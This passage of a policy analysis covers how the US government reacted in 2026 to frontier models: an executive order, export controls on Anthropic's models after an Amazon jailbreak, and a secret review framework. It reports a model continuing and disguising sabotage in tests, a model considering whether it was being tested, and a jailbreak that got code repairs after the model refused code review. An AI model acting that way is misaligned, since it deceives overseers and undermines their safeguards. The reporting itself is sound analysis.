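The private briefings are the strongest reason to doubt that the government was reacting to what Anthropic published. Vance's concern grew after a briefing, and the bank meeting took place on the day of the announcement. Officials would probably have held that meeting even if Anthropic had told them the same things privately and published nothing.

Banks were another source of alarm. Mueller (2026) reported in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries* that Bessent took a more active part in AI policy after financial institutions warned that advanced models threatened the systems through which banks send each other money. These warnings may not have been fully independent of Anthropic's announcement, since JPMorgan Chase was a Glasswing partner and other banks could read it. But officials seem to have listened to the banks as well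 as to Anthropic.

A change of staff also helped bring about the order. Tech Brew's *Trump's AI reversal* observed that Wiles and Bessent, who took over much of AI policy when Sacks left, were more concerned about security. Sacks had dismissed Anthropic's warnings in 2025 as a strategy to win favorable regulation, and told a podcast this spring that people were treating Mythos "like some existential threat". In Kingdon's terms, from the previous section, the political climate had become more favorable to restrictions just before the problem arrived, and a solution already existed because Commerce had agreements to test models before release. If the same report had come out a year earlier, it might have led to little more than a hearing.

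Similar models were also on the way. A week after the announcement, Jack Clark of Anthropic said Mythos was not a "special model" and that other companies would have systems like it within months, as Fortune (2026) reported. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon came close to Mythos in tests by OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI consulted the administration before giving selected users a version for cybersecurity work. An administration worried about hacking would have faced the same question by May even if Anthropic had said nothing. The order applies to any developer whose model passes the threshold, which is what one would expect if officials were responding to what the models can do rather than to Anthropic's disclosure.

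The government's informal actions were less even. In late April it asked Anthropic not to give Mythos to more companies. According to Kahn, it did not apply the same scrutiny when OpenAI expanded access to GPT-5.5, even though that program was less restrictive than Glasswing. Possible reasons include the publicity, Mythos being first and slightly more capable, and Anthropic's existing dispute with the Pentagon. Anthropic, which had published the alarming report, was the only company that officials visibly held back that spring. But *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), which Anthropic published on the day Trump signed the order, announced that the company was extending access to about 150 more organizations after weeks of work with partners and the government.

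Publication probably made the response faster and broader. It gave journalists and Bannon's allies a model to point to, and it made it harder for the White House to do nothing after the cancelled signing. But staying silent was hardly realistic, because more than 50 organizations were going to use the model and someone would have talked about it.

### What the lobbying changed

Opponents of regulation helped to limit the order, whether or not the report helped to produce it. The most visible change between the May draft and the June order was the cut from 90 days to 30. Some people in the industry had asked for 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR. The one other notable difference BGR found was that the final version added the Commerce secretary to the officials whom the drafting agencies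 had to consult. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the two texts nearly identical.

The clause against mandatory licensing was already in the draft that Trump refused to sign, word for word, so it was not a concession to the callers. The Washington Times (2026) nevertheless presented it as part of how the signed version struck a balance. Sean Cooksey of BGR, a former counsel to Vance, thought Sacks had won the battle over delay but "lost the war".

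That judgment leaves out the administration's earlier retreat, between May 6 and May 20, from talk of drug-style approval to a draft that allowed developers to decline. Industry groups and Sacks's allies had objected to the drug comparison, and Wiles had distanced the White House from it. Trump's dislike of regulation may have made a strict order unlikely in any case. CSIS concluded that concern about Mythos had changed the administration's overall approach very little, since sharing models remained voluntary and the final order cut the window to 30 days. It also doubted that the order would change how developers deal with the government in practice, because most leading developers had already agreed to let Commerce test their models. On this view, the order mainly brought more agencies into an existing arrangement.

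The order is weak evidence that publishing invites restrictions, because it placed no binding duty on developers and the company that published the report supported the voluntary system at its center. But it had the government define a class of dangerous models and decide which models belong to it. Sacks and others feared that officials would later make the system compulsory, and the definition would make that easier.

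### Why the order covers hacking but not misbehavior

Anthropic published its capability findings and its misbehavior findings in the same document. The order responds only to the capability findings, and nothing in it deals with a model that does something its user never asked for. The order's threshold for a covered frontier model depends on cyber abilities, so a model that often ignored instructions but was poor at hacking would not qualify. Section 4, on crime, directs the attorney general to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers.

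Ritika Verma and Mariami Tkeshelashvili of the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, had warned about this gap in April in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* (2026). They argued that policymakers should worry about what a capable model might do when it has a hard goal and weak constraints, as well as about what a criminal might ask of it. They cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute that started Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage. The model continued the sabotage twice as often as earlier models and often tried to disguise what it was doing, but it did not start any sabotage unprompted.

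Anthropic's assessment is one likely reason for the omission. The company said it withheld the model largely because of its cyber abilities, and it rated the risk from misbehavior as very low. It also reported that it had not seen the final version misbehave as severely as the early ones. An official who believed the system card would have dealt with hacking first.

Hacking also threatened things that existing government agencies were already responsible for, and they had familiar remedies, such as patching software or limiting access. The Treasury protects the financial system, CISA defends civilian networks, and the NSA knows how to assess a cyberattack. No agency of similar weight was responsible for dealing with models that disobey their developers, and no bank was raising that problem with the Treasury.

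A short government review might not have caught the misbehavior. Anthropic held its own 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, but the most worrying behavior appeared only later, during monitored internal use. In about 29% of the transcripts from its main set of behavioral tests, Anthropic also found signs that the model privately considered whether it was being tested, which makes good behavior in a test less reassuring. And the order's 30 days begin when a developer is nearly ready to share a model with partners, when its own staff may already have been using it for weeks. Mythos Preview went into internal use on February 24, six weeks before the announcement.

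Politics probably mattered as well. One source quoted by Frazier and Rozenshtein dismissed even the cyber draft as "just something doomers wanted", a mocking term for people who fear that AI will cause a catastrophe. Officials who wanted an order had good reason to limit it to hackers, banks and hospitals, which Republicans already cared about, and to leave out model misbehavior, such as a model emailing a researcher in a park. There is no direct evidence that the drafters considered a misbehavior clause and dropped it. The May draft did not contain one either, so the last-minute lobbying cannot explain why the final order lacks one.

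## Why did the government restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5?

On June 12, 2026, ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed mandatory licensing, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to let any foreign national use its two newest models. The immediate trigger was a private report to the government from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, whose researchers had found a way past one model's safeguards. Anthropic's publications could have mattered only by shaping how officials understood Amazon's warning.

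### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. Fable 5 was for the general public, so smaller AI systems called classifiers screened its conversations and passed any request that looked like hacking to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too. It called this a safety margin, because a user who got slightly past the classifiers would still be some way from anything dangerous.

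The government knew the release of Fable 5 was coming and did not object, according to a source close to Anthropic in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). In the weeks before the release, the US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organizations and Anthropic's staff spent a total of thousands of hours trying to break the model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reported that none of them had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a wide range of requests. Anthropic had also warned at launch that narrower jailbreaks were possible and that someone would probably find a universal one eventually.

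Anthropic's relations with the security agencies had already worsened over who could use the earlier Mythos model. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) relays a Washington Post account in which Anthropic gave officials a list of 111 organizations, many of them overseas, that would receive access. Officials approved the list, then learned of about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company they suspected of having ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked. The Post also reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* notes that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the Post. His ownership is a reason for some caution because the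 story makes Amazon's part in the affair look smaller.

Amazon's researchers tested Fable 5 soon after its release, got it to provide security information it should have withheld, and promptly told Anthropic. Two sources familiar with Amazon told Herrera and Nolan that the finding reached the White House almost by chance. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it during a call about something else, and officials encouraged him to take it to Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the response to Mythos. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak and said he was also concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies.

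Other accounts suggest this was less accidental. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) cites a Politico source who said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials between Thursday evening and Friday morning. The Cognitive Revolution's podcast summary *AI:AM #3* traces the alarm to a mandatory form on which an Amazon engineer truthfully recorded a jailbreak, but that account is unconfirmed.

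The two sides also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had on Friday, June 12. An administration official told Axios that officials had spent hours early that day trying to get the company to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the company was told in a 1 p.m. call to take down both models within 90 minutes because of a national security threat, and was given no further details. Anonymous officials said Amodei had not made himself available when the White House called. Anthropic disputed this, saying he was on the phone within 75 minutes (Fortune, 2026).

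On the phone, Amodei argued that the gap was narrow and that other models could do the same things. Bessent told Amodei that this was a bad decision, according to Politico, as cited in Nolan. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that imposed the license requirement and warned of criminal and civil penalties. Trump had approved the decision, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*. By about 10 p.m. Anthropic had switched off both models for everyone because it could not check its users' nationality.

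### The letter's legal basis

Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown described. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows Commerce to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

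The regulation concerns military intelligence in a defined set of countries, but Lutnick's letter applied it to every foreign national, including Canadians and Anthropic's own foreign engineers. A Harvard Law Review essay noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Just Security called the order's breadth unprecedented, although the government had issued letters of this type before.

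On June 18, four House members, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick to ask whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute requires before the department identifies an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked whether the worrying ability was unique to one developer and whether Commerce had held all models to the same standard.

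Lawyers also doubted that the models were "technology" in the legal sense. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Mayer Brown noted that the letter did not identify one. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". He said Lutnick had relied on powers never designed for publicly accessible AI systems, especially ones that people use only remotely. A Biden-era rule that created a control category for model weights might have given Commerce a better legal basis, but the Trump administration had abandoned that rule in May 2025 as a burden on innovation.

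No court ruled on the order. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to vacate it, and The Next Web reported that Legion planned to seek an injunction. Legion dropped the case after access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Anthropic complied and negotiated. A company in its position had good reason not to sue, since even a successful case could have taken longer than the talks did.

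In July, Kessler, the head of the bureau, defended the lack of an interagency review to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, saying that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review license applications. In S&P Global's account of the exchange, Kessler explained how such letters normally work but did not answer the House members' question about the separate process for emerging technologies.

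Kessler also denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said it rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests frontier models, was responsible for that evaluation. His account is hard to reconcile with the timing. The government had been testing Fable 5's safeguards for weeks and had let the release go ahead. If its own evaluation had shown an unacceptable risk, it would probably have acted before June 9. The main change between Tuesday and Friday was that officials heard from Amazon and other companies.

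### How the models came back

Senior Anthropic technical staff were in Washington by Sunday, June 14, but the talks had stalled by Tuesday. Government officials reportedly wanted safeguards that nobody could bypass, which many security experts consider impossible for any current model. About 100 cybersecurity professionals signed an open letter calling for the controls to end. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that European politicians began to describe Washington's power to cut off access as a "kill switch".

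The talks went better after Anthropic changed negotiators. Tom Brown, a co-founder and the company's chief compute officer, met Lutnick and other officials, while Amodei took a hands-off role that reduced friction, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 26, Lutnick exempted a list of trusted organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", Axios reported, and left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

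Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1, after an absence of about 18 days. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman (2026), who saw the letter for Reuters, reported that the conditions were that Anthropic work with the government on protocols for these and future models and inform it of any malicious activity, and that Anthropic had agreed to them. Sobhan also reports that the company committed to look for security risks and deal with them. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the license requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

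Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) criticized the letter for setting no criteria for reimposing controls and providing no notice, hearing or appeal. The law firm had represented Legion and was not neutral, but the wording that Reuters quoted supports the complaint, since "should circumstances change" could cover almost anything. Anthropic has to report malicious use of its models to the government, which could therefore cite the company's own reports as a reason to restrict the models again.

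Anthropic publicly promised more than the letter's brief terms. In *Redeploying Fable 5*, it offered designated agencies early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, so that officials could test the models and their safeguards before a broad release. It also promised to dedicate staff and computing power to joint research, notify agencies of significant jailbreaks, and show them its threat intelligence reports before publishing them. The last promise means some of Anthropic's future alarming reports will reach officials before the public.

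Both sides described the outcome as cooperation. According to Bove (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests. Anthropic thanked its partners and in effect asked Congress for a better approach, saying that strong regulation should apply the same rules to every frontier developer.

### What had Amazon found?

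The fullest outside account of Amazon's report comes from Katie Moussouris, who founded the security company Luta Security and sits on a Commerce Department technical advisory committee. Anthropic gave her the report to review. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026).

In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, Moussouris wrote that the researchers had used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but complied when they asked it to fix the code. The researchers then did further work by hand to produce scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argued that defenders do this every day, so the model was behaving as it should.

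Kahn (2026) explained in *‘Fix this code’* that someone might still worry because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the repair to learn where the flaw was. Anthropic acknowledged that in one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw.

Anthropic's main defense was the comparison it had made on June 12 with GPT-5.5 and other models. By June 30 it had tested this more thoroughly and found that GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the same flaws. Every model it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the one exploit demonstration. The security professionals' open letter similarly named GPT-5.5 and Kimi among the models that could review code for flaws.

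Officials were concerned about the abilities that the safeguards blocked. Fable 5 was Mythos 5 with extra safeguards, so a gap in them might give users access to abilities that GPT-5.5 did not have. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not exceed the bar that Mythos had set. On this view, it hardly matters that the researchers extracted only simple findings, because they had used easy code and someone with a harder target might get more.

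This is a reasonable worry, and the comparison with GPT-5.5 does not fully answer it. The tests Anthropic described on June 30 used the flaws in Amazon's report, which weaker models could also find. A more informative test would check whether the same technique gets Fable 5 to reveal flaws that only Mythos 5 can find. Anthropic replied that the technique had reached only into the safety margin and had exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. If so, the finding was a false alarm about a cautious system. A less cautious developer would not have blocked the request, so its model could not have failed in this way.

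Later events partly support Moussouris, who had written that nobody could meaningfully fix the behavior and that trying would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, so a fix was possible. But the company admitted that the classifier also blocked harmless requests more often during routine coding, the drawback she had predicted. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

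### Security or defiance?

A real security concern explains much of the government's decision to restrict the models. Several companies raised the alarm, the NSA had reportedly wanted controls for some time, and the officials who took the calls were responsible for banks and infrastructure. In *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, Albergotti (2026) cited a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the White House never mentioned this suspicion in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. Gizmodo connected it to the South Korean company, whose access had already ended, so the suspicion is poor evidence that anyone had exploited the gap in Fable 5.

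The jailbreak alone does not explain why Lutnick's letter also restricted Mythos 5, which was available only to selected partners. The alarm had been about Fable 5's safeguards. Mythos 5 then returned first, even though it had fewer safeguards. That order makes more sense if officials cared mainly about who had access. The June 26 exemption gave the government control over the list of Mythos 5 users, which it had been arguing about with Anthropic before Fable 5 existed. Amazon's report may have given officials who already wanted that control a reason to act at once.

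The administration said it acted because Anthropic had refused a reasonable request. Sacks, who still advised the White House, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and had reluctantly issued the controls after he refused. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that "this would have never happened" if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access.

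The core of this account is probably true, since Anthropic did dispute the finding and kept the model running until the letter arrived. It explains why the government used a binding order instead of a request. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to officials' request to limit its GPT-5.6 release, and it received no such letter. Still, Anthropic was given 90 minutes to withdraw a product used by hundreds of millions of people, without details of the threat, so it had little chance to give a considered answer. The claim that export controls were a last resort is also hard to reconcile with the report that the NSA was asking for them before there was a jailbreak.

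### The quarrel with the Pentagon

By June, Anthropic and the administration had been in conflict for months. The Pentagon wanted a contract that allowed it to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic wanted exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and for autonomous weapons. After the talks failed, the administration banned federal use of Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The government had never before applied that label to an American business. The label kept the military from using Anthropic's models and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work.

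Some people suspected that the export controls continued the administration's hostility toward Anthropic. Dean Ball, who had briefly served in the Trump administration, said it was impossible to tell whether the move was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery", Nolan reported. Some of the hostility was personal. At a congressional hearing in April, the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, called Amodei "an ideological lunatic", according to Fortune. An unnamed source complained to Axios that Anthropic had sent Amazon's report to Moussouris, whom the administration regarded as a "radical Democrat". Kahn reported a suggestion that this had helped bring on the controls. A reviewer's politics don't affect what a model can do, so if the complaint reflects how officials reasoned, security was not their only concern.

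Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, and several facts support his denial. Relations had improved by April, when Axios called Amodei's meeting with Wiles and Bessent a sign of a thaw. *Inside the White House's AI power center* (Axios, 2026) reports that Bessent, who took Amazon's warning, was seen as more reasonable than Hegseth. Commerce also lifted its controls within three weeks, and neither side disclosed any concession on weapons or surveillance. An administration determined to punish Anthropic could have kept the controls in place much longer while the company was preparing to go public.

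The two actions also had different purposes. Axios, which broke the news, observed that one branch of the government had labeled Anthropic's models too dangerous for its own use, while another considered them too dangerous for foreigners. The feud more convincingly explains why officials would not take Anthropic's word on June 12. When Amodei told them the jailbreak was minor, officials who already distrusted the company could easily have heard that as arrogance, and the talks improved once someone else spoke for Anthropic.

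### Did Anthropic's warnings prepare the ground?

In April, Anthropic said Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release widely. In June it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public and relied on safeguards to make this acceptable. Those positions are consistent, but together they meant that the case for releasing Fable 5 depended on its safeguards. Even a small gap in them could then look like the failure of the only barrier between the public and a dangerous model. A similar finding about a coding assistant that nobody had described as dangerous would probably not have reached the Treasury secretary within two days.

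Officials also used Anthropic's language against it. Sacks wrote that the company had always said safety "must be top priority" and accused it of now putting a consumer product first. Anthropic's warnings may also have helped Commerce legally. Much of the public record on the models' reported offensive abilities came from Anthropic, and Mayer Brown, though skeptical of much of the letter, thought that record gave a factual basis for the finding of a risk from foreign military intelligence.

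This case is limited evidence that alarming reports invite restrictions. Officials had learned about Mythos from private briefings, and several agencies had used it, so they did not need a published report to believe that it was powerful. Anthropic's warnings also cannot explain the timing, because they had been public for two months and the government had still let Fable 5 go on sale. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had come close to Mythos in tests, but OpenAI had described it less dramatically, so alarming language could explain why the government treated the two companies differently. Anthropic's feud with the Pentagon could also explain it, and a single company's experience is not enough to separate the two explanations.

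The most likely explanation combines these causes. Amazon's report prompted the government's request, and the government made it an order when Anthropic resisted. Some officials already wanted controls because they worried about who could use Mythos, and the feud had left officials with little trust in Anthropic's judgment. Anthropic's earlier disclosures probably made Amazon's finding seem more serious, but there is no good evidence that they would have led to a restriction without Amazon's report.

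### Why prior testing did not help

Disclosure seems to have earned Anthropic little trust in this case. The company had shared its models with government testers for nearly two years, given notice of the release and published the limits of its safeguards. It got some benefit, since officials contacted it before acting, but they gave it only hours and rejected its technical assessment.

Part of the reason may be that nobody had agreed in advance how severe a non-universal jailbreak had to be before the government should intervene. Testers had looked for a universal jailbreak and found none, and Amazon's finding did not contradict this. Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google only after the shutdown. It would score a jailbreak by how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attacker would need,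 and how easily others could discover it. Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. With an agreed scale, the two sides could have argued on June 12 about the jailbreak's severity instead of whether the company was being serious.

Testing also gave Anthropic no formal protection. Executive Order 14409 had set no standard for a model to pass, and the agencies had until August to build the framework. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera praised Anthropic's cooperation but questioned whether the government had the authority to make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the order's voluntary path, S&P Global reported. Commerce had just used those tools on Anthropic, even though the company had given the government weeks to test its model.

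## Does federal review depend on what companies report?

Anthropic's case alone doesn't show whether officials were responding to its warnings, its feud with the Pentagon or what its models could do. OpenAI's case is a better test because the company had warned less and had no feud with the Pentagon. Two weeks after the June 12 letter, the government held back OpenAI's newest model too.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

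OpenAI had been previewing GPT-5.6 for government officials for about a month, including in meetings between Altman and the White House in early June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). A source in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) said this work began before Anthropic switched off its own models.

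Quartz (2026) reported that the White House's national cyber director's office and Office of Science and Technology Policy asked for the limited release because they wanted to test the model's security first. OpenAI had thought it might need to release the model in stages, but it had not expected officials to approve each customer or limit the launch to about 20 companies. It agreed to both conditions.

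OpenAI described the model's dangers in measured terms. *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, published on June 26, called Sol, the flagship version, OpenAI's most capable model yet for cybersecurity. Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on a hacking benchmark called ExploitBench while producing about a third as much output. In tests on the browsers Chromium and Firefox, it found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack but did not assemble a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI concluded that Sol fell short of "Critical", the top level of cyber risk in its safety policy, and planned to release it generally within weeks.

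Anthropic said in April that Mythos Preview was too dangerous for general release. OpenAI made no such claim about GPT-5.6, but officials still held it back. OpenAI's post cannot have caused the request, because the press had reported the request a day earlier. Officials must have relied mainly on what they had learned in private.

OpenAI complied but objected to this kind of process becoming "the long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from users, including people who defend computer systems. The company said it accepted the limits as the best route to a broad release while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process.

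The limits lasted 13 days. The Commerce Department's testing center, CAISI, ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions, Axios reported. On July 7 a source said the administration had cleared a broad launch, and OpenAI released the model to the public on July 9.

This is good evidence that a model's abilities can bring restrictions even when its developer has not sounded a public alarm. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took it to settle whether the government was singling out Anthropic. But OpenAI had been open with officials in private, and they would have had less to act on if it had shown them nothing. Anthropic's warnings may also have helped bring restrictions on OpenAI's model. If officials learned from Mythos to fear this class of model, OpenAI could not have prevented that effect by keeping quiet.

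### Google, Meta and xAI

Two other American developers released models in the same week. SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI, launched Grok 4.5 on July 8, and Meta launched Muse Spark 1.1 the next day. As far as is publicly known, the government did not hold back either model.

Grok 4.5's limited ability could easily explain why officials left it alone, since Axios judged that it trailed competitors' best models. But SpaceXAI also disclosed very little about it. *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6* (Park, 2026) reports that the company published no safety documentation with the model.

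Meta's case is harder to interpret. Weiss (2026) reported in *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* that the company claimed its model surpassed earlier products from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also said its tests found the model was within safe margins on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control, according to PPC Land. Officials had little reason to intervene if those tests were right, but the reassuring report may have spared Meta a review if they missed something.

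The government restricted models whose developers had reported strong hacking abilities and left alone models whose developers had reported low risk or nothing. Officials may have been responding to the abilities themselves or to the reports. We could tell which if a developer had said nothing about a model as good at hacking as Mythos, but no such case is publicly known from that summer. Political access could also explain the pattern, since Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had both personally lobbied Trump in May.

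Little is publicly known about how federal officials have treated Google. The Commerce Department removed from its website the details of its May testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*. Officials may have asked any of the three companies for changes or delays without the public knowing.

### What is known about the review framework

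The government improvised the limits on GPT-5.6 because agencies had not yet finished the voluntary framework that Trump had ordered on June 2. A White House official said on August 3 that the framework was complete, and staff presented it to selected companies the next day. The White House did not publish it. Axios reported in September that even the companies that attended were relying on memory, because they could not scan or photograph the final document.

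People briefed on the meetings told Axios that various administration officials would conduct the reviews, with no single office in charge. They said the framework defined a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but did not clearly define either term. One source later paraphrased the definition as the government telling companies "you know what I mean". The definition also sounds broader than the order's threshold, which concerns only cyber abilities. If the sources remembered it correctly, a finding about biological weapons might also count.

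During the 30 days of government access, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with limits on which employees could use it and detailed logs of who did. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release instead of early versions.

The framework exempts open models, whose weights anyone can download, so review does not depend only on what a model can do. An open model could be just as dangerous as a closed one, and its developer could not recall it after release. Mitchell reported in the Daily Signal that officials told companies they were considering adding open models. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) that a voluntary scheme was never the right tool for advanced open models from China.

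Officials can share the order's classified threshold with developers and researchers "as appropriate". The order does not classify the framework itself. When Axios raised this, an official replied that the administration did not have to broadcast something just because it was unclassified (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

Publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers, and a developer that knew the cutoff could adjust a model to score just below it. These are good reasons to keep the tests secret, but they hardly apply to procedural rules, such as who reviews a model or how a company can contest the result.

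A large developer can ask officials whether a model it is building is covered. Companies that missed the August meeting knew much less, and Semafor reported industry concern that they might stay out because they did not know what they would be joining. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that officials had largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview. In September more than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that it was still unpublished on September 10.

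The order sets no penalty for a company that declines a review, and the people who described the framework to reporters did not mention one. A source told Axios that the framework relied on companies wanting to be in the government's "good graces". Kessler, the export control chief, had sounded less friendly in July, when he mentioned to Congress the "tools" available for companies that did not take the voluntary path. No company is publicly known to have refused a review under the finished framework, so it is unclear how officials would react.

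### Voluntary review or de facto licensing?

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, makes the fullest case that companies now need government approval in practice to release a model, though no law requires it. It argues that the president now in effect decides which standards a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it, although no single step created this system. It also describes the export controls on Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer, and says OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic.

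That plausibly explains why OpenAI accepted such tight limits, but not why it was cooperating in the first place, since it had begun previewing the model before Commerce acted against Anthropic.

Some critics on the right also call this licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) complained in a blog post, *What Should Be Done* (2026), that nobody, including the administration, knew the requirements for approval. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the administration seemed to be "concocting" something more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's policy. David Sacks, who had warned Trump in May that voluntary review might turn into licensing, wrote in June that the country would depart from its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

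When Axios reported that OpenAI had approval to release GPT-5.6, a White House official answered that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models. The official cited the order's clause against mandatory licensing and said any tests or meetings with government experts were voluntary.

This describes the order correctly. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* also explains why companies might volunteer without any threat. The leading developers get to help write the rules and choose the "trusted partners" who receive new models early, and both could protect them from smaller competitors. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the government coerced them.

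Anthropic's experience is more telling. It resisted an informal request on June 12 and received a binding order the same day. That is only one case, and Anthropic had other quarrels with the government, but any company's lawyers would now hesitate to advise refusing a similar request. The White House official's statement that releases are entirely up to companies is hard to believe for models officials consider dangerous.

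Still, licensing normally applies to everyone who sells a given kind of product, and Grok 4.5 and Muse Spark 1.1 seem to have been released without a government hold. The term "licensing" fits the few models that most worry officials better than it fits the whole industry. The developers of those models also lack some protections that a formal license would usually give them, such as published criteria and a way to appeal. Just Security noted that the order sets no limit on how long a model can stay with trusted partners before its public release.

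### The government stops publishing its own tests

Outsiders had been able to compare companies' claims with CAISI's public reports. In June, administration officials told the center to pause public reports on its model reviews while agencies carried out the new order, according to a Wall Street Journal story summarized in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

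Members of both parties objected to the pause. In a letter released on June 30, Republican Senator Ted Budd asked the White House to let the center resume publishing (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). In August, Democratic Representative Ro Khanna (2026) asked Lutnick why the center had stopped publishing information about propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. Such findings have little to do with classified hacking tests, so the pause seems to have gone further than the order required.

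The administration removed Collin Burns, an AI researcher, as the center's director four days after he took over in April. CyberScoop reported that his replacement, Chris Fall, left within months and that the head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology became acting director. By October the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI.

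Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. On November 8 two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), added that the center still had no permanent leader and was not publishing its research.

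Some people think moving the center closer to the president could bring it more money and influence. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Critics told the AP that the White House might alter or mute findings to please the industry.

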